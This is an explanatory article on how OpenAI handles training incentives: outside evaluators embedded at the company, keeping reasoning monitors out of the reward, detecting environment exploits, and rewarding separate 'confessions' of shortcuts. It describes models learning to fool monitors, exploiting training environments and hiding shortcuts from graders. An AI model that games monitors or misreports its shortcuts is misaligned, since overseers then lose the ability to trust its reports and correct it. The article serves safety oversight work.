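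Outsiders may soon see more of how OpenAI trains its models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI systems on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine, among other things, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI will provide selected training checkpoints, training data and evaluation results. Scores for each objective would bear directly on that claim, because they show which part of the reward favoured a given behaviour. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives, although OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information.

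### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

If a monitor's verdict counts towards the reward, the model can learn to satisfy the monitor without behaving any better. Under OpenAI's guidelines, monitors may therefore read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the automated graders that help set the reward should not.

Companies have not always kept the two apart. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders could see the models' reasoning during some of the training for recent OpenAI models. Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI was less worried about these particular incidents after investigating them, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful to monitors.

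The guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their training environment. Exploit detection then becomes part of the reward, so developers need a separate detector outside the reward to tell whether the exploits have stopped or only become harder to detect.

OpenAI has also tried rewarding a model for a separate "confession", written after its answer, in which it reports any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer. This amounts to a reward vector with two entries that aren't added together. If admitting a shortcut reduced the reward for the answer, the model could get more reward by denying the shortcut whenever the grader was unlikely to notice.

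The grader can reward honesty only if it can establish what the model did, and confessions don't reveal errors the model fails to detect. A change in the confession rate is also ambiguous. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 10% of its answers, confesses to 80% of them, and falsely confesses in 5% of its other answers. It then confesses in 12.5% of all answers. If that rate drops to 8.5%, the model may have cut its shortcuts to 4.7% of answers, or it may take as many as before and confess to only 40% of them. Reviewers can distinguish these cases by auditing answers without a confession. In a sample of 400, they should find about 4 shortcuts if the model takes fewer shortcuts, and about 26 if it confesses to fewer of them.
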